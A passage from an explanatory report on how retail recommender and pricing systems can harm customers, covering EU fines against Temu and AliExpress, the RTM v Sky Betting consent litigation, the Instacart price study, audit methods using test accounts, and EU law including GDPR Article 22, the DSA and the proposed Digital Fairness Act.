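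A product can also be dangerous in itself. Somebody has to buy and test a charger to find out that it overheats, because analysing clicks will not show this. An independent testing organisation did such tests for the European Commission during the investigation of Temu, the Chinese-owned online marketplace. The Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to severe risks because they contained excessive levels of chemicals or had small parts that could come off and suffocate a child.

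The Commission announced the fine on 28 May 2026. It found that Temu's risk assessment for 2024 relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about Temu's own site, and seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal products. It also found that Temu had not properly assessed how its recommender and the influencers it pays to promote products could spread illegal ones.

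The tests covered selected products, so they don't give a failure rate for the whole site. The Commission faulted Temu for not studying this effect of the recommender, but did not publish a measurement of it. There is still good reason to expect the effect, because a manufacturer that leaves out safety components can charge less, and low prices attract clicks. If 8% of customers would buy an unsafe charger and 5% would buy a safe one, a system that ranks by probability of purchase puts the unsafe one first.

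Temu called the fine "disproportionate", according to the German broadcaster DW. Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had since accepted the company's improvement plan. The fine settled only one of four lines of investigation. Another, on the transparency of Temu's recommender, was still open in May, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU tests limits of platform risk assessments with 200 million Temu fine*.

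Checking products by category isn't enough either. In July the Commission fined another marketplace, AliExpress, €550 million. A summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *European Commission fines AliExpress a record 550 million* (2026), explains that dishonest sellers could avoid the site's product checks by listing goods in the wrong category. A recommender that relies on the seller's category would miss the same goods.

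### How Sky Betting treated a problem gambler

The best-documented case of ordinary marketing reaching a customer at special risk involves the British company Sky Betting and Gaming. The courts call the customer RTM to protect his identity. He had a gambling problem when he bet with the company between 2017 and 2019, but had overcome it by early 2019. He then sued, claiming that the company's profiling and marketing had led him to gamble and lose more than he otherwise would have.

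According to Computer Weekly's *High Court*, which quotes the trial judgment, Sky Betting tracked about 500 data points on each customer's behaviour and updated them continuously. Its marketing team used propensity models, which predict how likely a customer is to do something. The judge described "something of a continuous feedback loop" based on customers' responses. The company classed RTM as a "high-value" customer, and its witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be those most at risk of harm.

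Sky Betting had a safeguard that could stop marketing to people who showed signs of trouble, but it never identified RTM as being at high enough risk. The judge found that its spending thresholds were higher than a man of his modest means could realistically reach, even when he was spending all the money he could get. None of the company's later grounds of appeal concerned this finding. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1428* (2026), the marketing emails ran from July 2017 until late 2018 or early 2019, when the company suspended his account on safer-gambling grounds.

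### What the courts have decided about consent

The central question at trial was whether RTM had agreed to all this. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), he clicked "accept and close" in April 2017 on a notice about cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a visitor. In July the company recorded that he had opted in to marketing, which he didn't remember doing. In April 2018 he ticked boxes to confirm that he had read and accepted a new privacy notice, though he said he hadn't read it.

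In January 2025 Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled in the High Court that none of this amounted to valid consent. She accepted that he had deliberately done things that indicated agreement, but found that his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely. She concluded that the company's use of cookies, its profiling and its direct marketing were unlawful.

The Court of Appeal overturned that decision on 21 April 2026. Lord Justice Warby held that the test for consent is objective. A company must show that the customer did something that signified agreement, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A court judges this from outward facts, such as what the company told the customer and what choices it offered. The company doesn't have to prove what the customer was thinking, and whether the customer was vulnerable doesn't matter for this purpose.

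Warby relied first on the wording of the legislation, which defines consent as an outward indication of a person's wishes, and on earlier court decisions. He added that if hidden vulnerability could cancel consent, no company could ever be sure it had consent, however good its procedures. He said the problem would extend to other trades, most obviously the sale of alcohol, including by grocers. He also found it unfair to decide the case on a theory that neither side had argued. There was no evidence that the company had used cookies to create the messages RTM complained about, because it built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions. Since the ruling on consent was wrong, the judge could not treat the profiling as automatically unlawful.

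Under the appeal judges' ruling, what a company knows about a customer may still matter. Sky Betting and the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, had both suggested that consent might fail if the company knew, or should have known, about an addiction. Warby rejected this as part of the test for consent, but suggested that using someone's data might not be "fair", a separate legal requirement, if the company knew or should have known that something had compromised the customer's ability to choose. A court could then consider whether the company had broken the gambling regulator's code for protecting vulnerable people.

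RTM had not argued his case that way, so these remarks don't bind later courts. Still, Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective not subjective* (2026) advises organisations to watch this line of argument, and an analysis in the New Law Journal describes the judgment as a reminder that vulnerability still matters.

No court has yet finally decided whether Sky Betting treated RTM lawfully. The Court of Appeal sent the case back to the High Court, which still has to decide his claims that the company used his data unfairly and broke other data protection rules. The appeal judges postponed deciding which court should apply the objective test to his consent. A&O Shearman's *High Court rules on standard of consent required for profiling* notes that the trial judge had also left open a claim for misuse of private information and the question of compensation. The UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited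 and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) records that the justices allowed part of his further appeal to proceed on 28 September 2026. One of the questions he raised is whether consent is purely objective.

### Whether to look for vulnerable customers

If a company can be at fault because it should have known about an addiction, it has a reason to look for signs of one. But customers may not want a company to make an inference as sensitive as "probably addicted to gambling". RTM argues that the company's data revealed his addiction and therefore deserved the special protection the law gives to health information, but the company could also have used that data to recognize that it should leave him alone.

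There is a strong argument that a company that doesn't otherwise profile its customers shouldn't make such inferences at all. A label can leak or reach the marketing team, and when a condition is rare, most of the people labelled with it may not have it. The argument is weaker for a company like Sky Betting, whose models had already detected RTM's heavy gambling and classed him as a valuable customer because of it. If such a company doesn't look for addiction, it still exploits heavy gambling and only loses the chance to protect customers like him.

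A company can instead let customers declare what they want to avoid. The company then doesn't have to guess, and a customer who has stopped drinking can hide wine without explaining why. Warby also observed that if a customer tells a company about a condition that casts real doubt on his ability to choose freely, his agreement might no longer count as unambiguous. But people may not use such a setting when they need it most. RTM said that if he had ticked the boxes about his data, he did it to make them go away. He seems unlikely to have looked for a setting that would have kept him from betting.

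Others would leave this to industry regulators. Warby thought that using the law of consent to fill gaps in the protection of gamblers would intrude on a matter for Parliament. That makes sense for betting, which has a regulator and a code of practice, but a grocer selling wine and slimming products may have no equivalent. The EU is considering rules on vulnerable consumers.

A company can also protect all its customers equally, without identifying who is at risk. The grocer, for example, could leave alcohol out of its reminder emails. Collins Rice noted that betting companies can let customers gamble without marketing to them. Protecting everyone means that most people who like wine would lose a convenience, but it also reaches those at risk whom no model would detect. It is clearly the right choice for the chemical in the Amazon case, since a shop can stop recommending a dangerous set of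 products without knowing who is suicidal.

It makes sense for the grocer to protect everyone first where that barely inconveniences customers, then offer settings, and infer vulnerability only for the serious risks that remain. The grocer should use these inferences only to remove promotions, never to add them, and should hide them from the marketing team and let them expire. The inferences will often be wrong, but a mistake would then mean that someone sees fewer wine offers for a few months, which is tolerable.

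The grocer should also avoid Sky Betting's mistake with spending levels. If an alert triggers at €200 of alcohol a week, a customer with €300 a week to live on could go from €10 of wine to €90, nearly a third of her income, without triggering it. A wealthy customer who regularly spends €250 on dinner parties would trigger it every week. An alert based on changes in each customer's own spending would flag the first customer's ninefold increase but not the second customer's steady spending, and the grocer wouldn't have to guess anyone's income. This alert would still miss a customer who was already drinking heavily when she opened her account, so the grocer can't rely on it alone.

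### Searching for combinations and unsafe products

A catalogue of 20,000 products contains about 200 million possible pairs and 1.3 trillion possible sets of three, so nobody can check them all. The grocer only has to check the sets its system shows. Staff can start with about 400 products that are hazardous in themselves, such as medicines, pesticides and strong cleaning products, and look at everything the system displays beside each one. At a minute and a half per product, that takes 10 hours. Staff should read each set as a whole, because two items may seem harmless until a third makes their purpose clear.

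A language model can screen the remaining products first by describing what someone could do with each set, and refer anything worrying to a person. An ordinary employee won't recognise every danger, so the grocer should have a pharmacist or a poisons specialist review the doubtful cases. After each retraining, staff need to read only the sets that have changed.

The same check should cover automatic emails and search suggestions. The families in the Amazon case allege that when customers typed the chemical's name, the search box suggested adding the word "suicide". If that is true, Amazon's search data already showed what some customers wanted the product for. The grocer can search its logs for product names that people often type together with words about self-harm or poisoning, without knowing who typed them.

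If outside sellers list products on the site, the grocer also has to buy and test some of them. Testing two samples would show whether the recommender spreads unsafe products, a risk Temu had not properly assessed. Staff draw 200 chargers at random from the catalogue and another 200 in proportion to how often the system recommends them. If 10 of the first sample (5%) and 30 of the second (15%) fail, the recommender is showing customers unsafe chargers about three times as often as random selection would. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance.

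### Testing with simulated customers

Staff can look for recommendations that harm particular people by creating test accounts that behave like customers at risk. For example, an account could buy wine every week for a year, then stop and begin buying alcohol-free beer. Suppose the system makes 1,800 recommendations to this account over the next 60 days. If wine makes up 2% of recommendations to customers in general, 36 of these would normally be for wine. If 108 are for wine, the system is responding to a customer's recovery as it would to a lost sale, by promoting wine at three times the usual rate to win the customer back.

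Other accounts could represent a customer who buys more slimming products and less food over time, or parents whose purchases for a new baby suddenly stop. After a while, staff should use each test account to buy the risky product once, then count the days until recommendations return to their earlier level. They should also test every spending alert with a small-budget account. Going by the High Court's description, Sky Betting's safeguard would have failed that test.

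Simulated customers behave only as their designers imagine. People who have recovered from an addiction or an eating disorder, and the charities that support them, will know patterns that engineers don't, so the grocer should pay some of them to help write the tests. Even if the system passes these tests, real customers may still come to harm in ways that nobody thought to simulate.

### Connecting complaints to the recommender

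Customers tell customer service when a product harms someone, while the recommender learns from clicks and purchases. If nobody links the complaints to the recommender, it can keep promoting a product after a parent has called to say that the product killed her child. The grocer needs to record the product number with every complaint and be able to look up whether the customer found the product through a search, a recommendation or an email.

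A single complaint or review that reports a death, serious injury or poisoning should be enough for software to remove the product from recommendations, emails and search suggestions immediately. An employee should read the report the same day. Most of these removals will turn out to be unnecessary, but they cost little and are easy to reverse. A filter that deletes reviews containing upsetting words may also delete a warning from a bereaved family, so it should send a copy of every review it deletes to the people responsible for safety.

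Milder complaints are more informative when staff look at many of them together. Suppose 10,000 purchases that began with a search lead to 10 complaints, while 10,000 purchases of the same products that began with a recommendation lead to 30. The system is then probably recommending those products to people they don't suit, and staff can look at what the 30 customers who complained have in common.

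The grocer should test this connection too. Every few months, someone outside the safety team can submit a fake injury report about a real product and time how long the product stays on the home page.

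## Checking prices, offers and exclusions set by profile

Ruth can ignore a row of biscuits, but she can't respond to a discount that the grocer sends only to other people, because she doesn't know it exists. When a recommender uses her profile to set a discount, hide a cheaper product or withhold an offer, it makes a decision for her, so the argument that the customer decides what to buy no longer applies.

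A system can even raise what she pays without changing a price. Suppose the grocer sells two similar oat milks, at €1.80 and €2.40. When both appear at the top of the search results, Ruth picks the cheaper one 70% of the time. If the system concludes that she doesn't care much about price and moves the cheaper one to the third page, she picks it only 10% of the time. Her average price per carton changes as follows:

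- Both visible: (0.7 × €1.80) + (0.3 × €2.40) = €1.98
- Cheaper one hidden: (0.1 × €1.80) + (0.9 × €2.40) = €2.34

She pays 18% more, and an employee who compared price labels would find nothing wrong.

The stakes are much higher when the offer is for credit, housing or work. If the grocer advertises a low-interest store card or a delivery job on its home page and the system shows it mainly to other people, Ruth may borrow at a higher rate elsewhere or miss a job she would have taken. She won't complain, because she doesn't know about the offer, and the log will contain no ignored recommendation or refund to alert the grocer.

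### Why two customers see different prices

If Ruth sees oat milk at €2.20 and her neighbour sees it at €2.00, the difference could have any of three main causes.

| Method | What decides Ruth's price | When it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Random price test | Chance | When the software assigns her to a new group |
| Demand-based pricing | How many people want the product and how much is available | When demand or supply changes, for her neighbour as well |
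| Personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing | Data about Ruth | When her profile changes |

A company can move from testing prices at random to setting them by profile. For example, a grocer can use a random test to measure how oat milk sales respond to a higher price of €2.20. If analysts then break down the same results by customer, they learn who keeps buying at that price, and the grocer can start charging those people more.

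### The Instacart price study

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) measured such gaps in grocery prices. Groundwork, an American economic think tank, worked with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. In September 2025, the three groups ran four tests by video call and one in a conference room, with 437 volunteers. In each test, everyone opened Instacart at the same time, selected the same store, put the same 18 to 20 products in a basket and sent in screenshots. The researchers could use the results from 193 people.

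About 74% of the products had more than one price, and some had five. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Basket totals varied by about 7% on average. At a Safeway supermarket in Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, depending on the shopper. Shoppers mostly fell into groups whose members saw identical prices for every product.

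The study did not show profiling. The researchers checked whether age, race, gender, income or previous use of Instacart explained the price differences, and found only small effects that could be due to chance. Instacart said it had assigned prices to customers at random and used no personal data. The results fit that explanation but can't confirm it, because the sample was small and unrepresentative, and the researchers could test only the traits they had asked about. They had no shopping history for the Safeway participants.

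Instacart's denial also left out discounts. The company told the researchers that food brands advertising on its platform may use behavioural data to decide who is offered a discount. For the customer, a personal discount of 40 cents has the same effect as a price 40 cents lower. On 22 December 2025 Instacart ended the price tests and promised that two families buying the same items from the same store at the same time would see the same prices. But it still lets shops and brands test promotions and discounts on customers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*.

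The study estimates that the price gaps could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, or 7% of its grocery spending. In a statement quoted by Grocery Dive, Instacart objected that this estimate assumes the results of short, random tests would stay the same for a year. The objection is sound if each test reassigns people at random, since a household would then pay more in some weeks and less in others. If the software kept a household in an expensive group, the extra cost would add up. The researchers priced each shopper's basket only once, so they couldn't tell which happens.

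Two smaller findings are reasons for an auditor to record what appears on the customer's screen, because the shop's own price list may not match it. Everyone at one store saw the same crackers for $3.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69, so the discount looked much better to some people than to others. Target, whose shops featured in two of the tests, said it had no business relationship with Instacart, which acknowledged that it had copied Target's public prices and added a charge.

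### What regulators know about surveillance pricing

In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began studying companies that sell pricing tools to other businesses. FTC (2025) presents its staff's early findings from documents supplied by six of these vendors, including Mastercard and McKinsey. Together, the six had at least 250 clients, including grocery stores, clothes shops and online casinos. Some of their tools set prices, while others ranked products or sorted customers into groups for discounts. The tools could use data such as a shopper's location, her past purchases, how far she scrolled and whether she highlighted a product's name with her mouse. Several vendors said their tools raised revenue by 2% to 5%.

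The staff illustrated these capabilities with hypothetical examples. A shop could show a new parent more expensive baby thermometers first. A pharmacy could exclude regular customers from a discount because they would probably buy anyway. A bank could offer different credit cards to someone whose browser was set to Spanish. The findings show that such tools are on sale, but they don't document any price that a shop charged a real customer. Some vendors denied that their products set individual prices.

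Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, complained that the outgoing majority had rushed the findings out. Ferguson now chairs the agency and has closed that study. Smalley (2026), in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*, quotes the agency's new position that it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from it. In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Walmart, Uber and Delta, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. They have 45 days to respond, which puts the deadline in mid-December. Until those answers are public, the most accurate summary may be the one in the FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), which concedes that the extent of the practice "is not well understood". (The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would also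 deal with personalised pricing, as Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) notes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*.)

Price gaps were even wider in tests of ride-hailing apps than in the Instacart study. For Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, 174 volunteers checked prices on dozens of Uber and Lyft routes in March and April 2026. Two people who looked up the same ride in Florida at the same time saw prices of nearly $95 and about $66, according to ClickOnDetroit (2026). On one Lyft route near Kansas City, 55 volunteers saw 29 different prices, Moneywise reports.

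Both companies deny setting prices according to who the rider is. Uber replied that its prices respond continuously to market conditions and that the inputs are not personal. The volunteers checked the price of each route at roughly the same time (Consumer Reports, 2026), which reduces the influence of demand but may not remove it. Checking the price from several identical accounts at once would show how much fares vary when riders do not differ. Any extra variation between real riders would need another explanation.

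### How advertising becomes skewed without anyone asking

The software that delivers adverts can also keep an offer from reaching people. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), a study of Facebook by Ali and colleagues, found that adverts for jobs and housing reached audiences skewed by sex and race even when the advertiser had set inclusive targeting. Both the advert's content and the advertiser's budget contributed to the skew.

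To see how content can do this, suppose the grocer advertises for delivery drivers and offers a platform €0.50 per click. From past behaviour, the platform predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. It values each view by multiplying the two figures:

- Shown to a man: 0.03 × €0.50 = €0.015
- Shown to a woman: 0.02 × €0.50 = €0.010

If the best competing advert is worth €0.012 to the platform, the platform shows the grocer's advert whenever the viewer is a man and never when the viewer is a woman. A difference of one click in a hundred is enough to exclude women completely, and, as with the second soup, the platform then gets no evidence that its estimate for women was too low. In practice, the competing adverts vary from one view to the next, so the skew would be partial.

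A small budget can also skew an ad towards men, even when men and women are equally interested in it. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, software that tries to get the most clicks for the money will spend it on men.

The studies of ad delivery that Chen and colleagues cite support the same conclusion. A job advert may reach fewer women than men because fewer women hold a licence the job requires, rather than because of the software. The grocer can check this by advertising two jobs that have the same requirements but employ different mixes of men and women. If one advert reaches mostly men and the other mostly women, qualifications can't explain the difference.

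### When personal prices help poorer customers

Charging everyone the same price can leave poorer customers worse off than personal prices would. Suppose a product costs a grocer €1. A hundred better-off customers would each pay up to €4 for it, and a hundred poorer ones would each pay up to €2. With a single price, the grocer can charge €3.90 and make a profit of €290 from the better-off group alone, or charge €1.90 and make €180 from everyone. It chooses €3.90, and the poorer customers go without. With personal prices, it can also sell to them at €1.90. They get the product, the grocer makes another €90, and nobody pays more than before.

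Now suppose only 20 customers would pay €4. The best single price is €1.90, which earns €108 compared with €58 at €3.90. Everyone can afford the product at that price, so personal prices would not help the poorer customers and would cost the other 20 an extra €2 each. Personalisation therefore helps poorer buyers only when the single price would have been too high for them.

It also matters why some people would pay more. The 20 customers might be rich, or they might be parents without a car who need milk tonight. The FTC worries, for example, about a grocery chain charging more for milk because its data shows several children in the household. Even a company that wants to charge by income needs to know what people earn, and Kroger's profile of Hazem Salem was badly wrong about that. If a profile instead overstated a poor customer's income, that customer would be charged the higher price.

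Competition can protect customers, because someone who gets a bad price can shop elsewhere. Without it, a company that knew exactly what each person would pay could take the entire benefit of every sale. But the FTC also cites Rhodes and Zhou, who found that consumers can be worse off when only some companies can personalise prices than when all or none can.

*Personalized grocery prices could help most shoppers while costing others more* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a paper by the economists Durrmeyer, Fournel and Samano, who used the 2018 records of 20,748 loyalty-card holders at an American supermarket to model personal prices in 24 product categories. In the model, profits rose and most customers got a better deal, but a smaller group could lose more than the majority gained. Because the prices were simulated, the results don't show what a shop would actually do with the data. They suggest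 that a grocer can't defend personal prices just by showing that most customers benefit.

### An audit with matched accounts

Suppose the grocer's staff suspect that its discount software charges households with babies more. They create eight pairs of test accounts. The two accounts in a pair have the same postcode, device, age and shopping history, except that one also buys nappies every week, and a coin toss decides which. Two months later, both accounts load the same basket at the same minute, and staff record the totals after all discounts. Subtracting the ordinary account's total from the nappy buyer's gives these gaps:

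+€1.20, +€0.80, +€1.50, −€0.30, +€0.90, +€1.10, +€0.40, +€0.80

They add up to €6.40, an average of €0.80 per basket. At one basket a week, that is €41.60 a year. If 100,000 of the grocer's customers have babies, together they would pay €4.16 million more a year.

A randomisation test shows whether chance could explain the gap. If nappies made no difference to the price, each pair's gap would have been the same size whichever account bought them, and the coin toss would have decided only whether it was positive or negative. Eight tosses can fall in 2⁸ = 256 ways. Only two, the actual result and the same result with the €0.30 gap made positive, give an average of €0.80 or more. Another two give −€0.80 or less.

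4 ÷ 256 = 1.6%

A gap this large in either direction would occur by chance in only about one audit in 64, which is good evidence that buying nappies raises the price.

Random price tests would produce a different pattern, such as gaps of +€5, −€6, +€4 and −€3. These gaps are far larger, but they average zero, so they give no sign that the trait matters. They can still hide a real effect. If random gaps have a standard deviation of about €4, the grocer would need around 200 pairs to have a good chance of detecting a difference of €0.80. Keeping the test accounts out of any price tests is much easier.

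A few mistakes can make the result look stronger or weaker than it is:

- **Counting one pair many times.** Twenty products in a basket, or a hundred reloads of the same page, still count as one pair, because the software may have put an account in a price group and left it there.
- **Using too few pairs.** With five pairs, the test can't give a figure below 2 ÷ 32 = 6.25%, however large the gaps are.
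- **Testing many traits.** If staff test 20 harmless traits and investigate any result below 5%, they should expect about one false alarm. They should repeat the test with new accounts before drawing a conclusion.
- **Ignoring real costs.** Delivery may cost more in some postcodes, so staff should compare prices for collection from the same shop.

Even if the grocer does not record race or sex, its software could respond to clues about them, so staff should also create pairs that differ only in first name, postcode or language setting.

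### Finding offers that customers never saw

Staff can use matched accounts to find hidden offers as well as price gaps. For each account, they can record the number of discounts, where the cheapest oat milk appears and whether the page shows the store card, then run the same test on the differences.

For offers of credit, housing or work, the grocer should also record everyone who qualified but didn't see the offer. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women qualify for the delivery job, and the system shows it to 6,000 of the men and 2,000 of the women. If 3% of each group who see it apply, 180 men and only 60 women apply. The grocer would miss this gap if it compared only the application rates among people who saw the job. If it doesn't know its customers' sex, it can make this comparison among volunteers who disclose it.

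The grocer can correct the difference by showing the job to everyone who qualifies. If the home page doesn't have enough space, the grocer can choose at random which of them see it there and list all its current offers on a page that any customer can open. It can do the same with a discount it can't afford to give everyone. A random draw costs no more per voucher than targeting the customers most likely to leave, though the grocer will probably keep fewer of them.

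## Applying the legal tests

Anyone deciding whether a recommender may run without human review also has to know which decisions the law lets software make alone. In the EU, the first test is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions. Most recommendations fall outside Article 22, but other rules still apply to them, and the European Commission has just proposed more.

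### When Article 22 applies

A decision falls under Article 22 if no person is meaningfully involved in it and it has a legal effect on someone or affects them "similarly significantly". A company may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The conditions are stricter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data.

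The grocer's recommendations clearly meet the first condition. Under the main guidance on Article 22, which the EU's data protection regulators adopted in 2018, token human involvement doesn't count, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A manager who approves each new version of the recommender has no influence over whether Ruth in particular sees an offer, so that approval doesn't take the decision outside Article 22.

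The second condition excludes most recommendations. According to the guidance, an effect is significant if it seriously affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, lasts a long time, or excludes or discriminates against them. Targeted advertising usually doesn't do this. The regulators' example is a fashion advert shown to women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region who probably like clothes. But advertising can cross the line, depending on four factors:

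- how intrusive the profiling is, for instance whether it follows people across websites and devices
- what the people concerned expect and want
- how the company delivers the advert
- whether the company uses knowledge of their vulnerabilities

The guidance illustrates the last factor with the example of someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees adverts for high-interest loans, takes one out and falls further into debt. The word "regularly" matters for a recommender because it lets a reviewer consider the whole series of adverts instead of asking whether any single one did serious harm. Under the guidance, a personalised price could also have a significant effect if it is so high that it shuts someone out of a product or service.

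### What the EU's top court added

A company can't avoid Article 22 just by letting someone else make the final decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could deny making a decision, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

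If the grocer turned Ruth's purchases into a reliability score and sold it to a lender, the grocer could therefore be making an Article 22 decision without seeing her loan application. The same reasoning could apply to a score that the grocer buys from an outside company. Reviewers should check how often the final decision departs from the score. If a low score almost always leads to a refusal, it matters little that an employee at the lender issues the refusal.

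*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what a company must explain after an automated decision. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had found her unable to pay. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that a company could show how changes to the personal data would have changed the outcome.

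Suppose Ruth needs 600 points to pay for a large order in instalments and scores 570. A useful explanation would be that a late payment in March lowered her score by 40 points, so without it she would have scored 610 and qualified. She can then check whether the payment was late. Neither "We consider your payment history" nor a list of 256 numbers would give her anything to check. A company that believes a full explanation would reveal a trade secret has to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

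### Where reform of Article 22 stands

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new version would list the circumstances in which companies may make solely automated decisions, instead of starting from a person's right not to be subject to them. Under the 2018 guidance, automation is necessary for a contract only if no less intrusive method would work. The proposal would settle the dispute over this test by letting companies rely on contractual necessity even if a person could have made the decision.

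An early compromise among member states dropped the Commission's proposed change to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' position on the package on 21 October, but the reform still needs the European Parliament's agreement. For now, reviewers should apply Article 22 as it stands. The outcome matters most for decisions such as instant credit, where a lender could use staff but would prefer not to. It makes little difference to ordinary product suggestions, because the Commission's version would still cover only decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect.

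### Rules for recommendations below the threshold

A recommendation that falls outside Article 22 still has to comply with the rest of the GDPR. Customers can refuse direct marketing and the profiling behind it without giving a reason, and the company must then stop. It must also assess the risks before starting any processing likely to put people at high risk. Regulators have published nine criteria for identifying such processing and say that meeting two is usually enough to require an assessment. The grocer meets at least two, since it scores people and does so on a large scale.

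Since May 2022, EU consumer law has generally required online sellers to tell customers before a purchase if the price was personalised using automated decision-making. Sellers don't have to reveal which data they used or what other people pay. They also don't have to give this notice when a price rises for everyone because demand is high.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with recommenders directly, but its duties depend on what kind of business runs them.

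| Duty | Who must comply | Would the grocer have to? |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the main parameters, meaning the criteria that matter most in choosing what to show and why | Online platforms, except small companies | Only if it hosts outside sellers or otherwise counts as a platform |
| Offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling | Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | No |
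| Assess and reduce systemic risks, including those the recommender creates | Very large platforms | No |

A shop that sells only its own stock isn't normally an online platform, because the DSA defines a platform as a service that stores and publishes information for its users. With 2 million customers, the grocer is also far below the threshold for a very large platform. It could offer a page of best sellers without profiling, as its holdout test already does, but the DSA wouldn't require it to.

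The Commission opened proceedings against the online fashion retailer Shein in February 2026, partly over the first two duties. It is examining whether Shein adequately explains its recommender and gives customers an easily accessible option without profiling. It is also looking at illegal products and at features that may be addictive, such as points and rewards for engagement. Opening proceedings doesn't establish a breach. A practical check for other shops is to compare their published explanation with their actual ranking formula, because "relevance" explains very little if profit margins or supplier payments also change the order.

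In June 2025 the Commission accepted binding commitments from AliExpress on matters including the transparency of its recommender. The dispute over illegal products continued and ended in the €550 million fine of July 2026. A platform that explains its rankings to customers therefore still has a separate duty to control what those rankings spread.

These thresholds leave a gap for medium-sized companies. If the grocer's recommender leads 20,000 people to drink two more litres of cola a week, no single recommendation is likely to fall under Article 22, and the grocer is too small to have to assess systemic risk. The problem is most likely to come up in the GDPR risk assessment, but only if whoever writes it considers how the recommendations affect people as well as the risk of data leaks.

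### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act*, proposed on 11 November 2026, would apply to companies of any size. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling, which dates from before personalisation became common. As a regulation, it would apply directly in all 27 member states without separate national versions.

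Article 12 of the Digital Fairness Act would bar companies from aiming profiling-based adverts at anyone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor, and from using sensitive data, such as health data, to target adverts at anyone (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The DSA already imposes similar limits on online platforms, so the main change would be for other companies, such as a grocer that sells only its own stock.

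Article 13 would ban personalised prices only when they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the company knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Article 12 would not ban every advert that exploits a vulnerability, although Kitson's (2026) summary of the package in *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* could suggest that it would. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included such a ban, but the article it proposed does not.

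### The problem with "reasonable certainty"

The same condition already applies to the DSA's ban on profiled adverts for minors. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, recommended extending that ban to online traders on the same condition. The condition is easier to apply to age than to vulnerability. A customer may have entered her date of birth, but few people tell a grocer that they are in debt or recovering from an addiction, so the grocer would usually have only a prediction.

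In the earlier base-rate example, only 1,800 of the 6,700 customers the model flagged had the condition. If the grocer charged all 6,700 more, it could argue that it wasn't reasonably certain about any of them, yet 1,800 vulnerable people would pay the higher price. If a court took reasonable certainty to mean, say, 95%, the model could wrongly flag at most about 95 customers, instead of 4,900. Hardly any model based on shopping data would be that accurate.

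The proposed Digital Fairness Act would expect companies to foresee customers' vulnerabilities, such as addiction and financial distress. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, fears that companies would have to monitor behaviour and process sensitive data to do so (Peters, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*).

Under Articles 12 and 13, companies needn't process extra personal data to find out whether someone is a minor or vulnerable, which largely answers this objection. The objection is stronger against the proposal's general test of unfairness, where the broader definition of vulnerability also applies. That definition includes misfortunes or circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Clearer guidance on what a company should foresee would help businesses and customers.

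Others welcome the broader definition. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, support recognising that vulnerability can come from someone's circumstances as well as their age or disability. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, also describes vulnerability as situational and gives exhaustion and loneliness as examples. Neither exhaustion nor loneliness would necessarily be grave enough to meet the proposed test. A customer who orders wine late at night after a bad week might therefore get no special protection, even if the grocer's software had learned that this was the best time to offer it.

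A reviewer can sensibly apply the condition without new surveillance by relying on the company's own model. If the model is good enough for the company to use in deciding who should pay more, the company shouldn't be able to call it too uncertain when asked whom it harmed. A reviewer can impose this rule even though the proposal doesn't clearly do so.

### Addictive features and shopping agents

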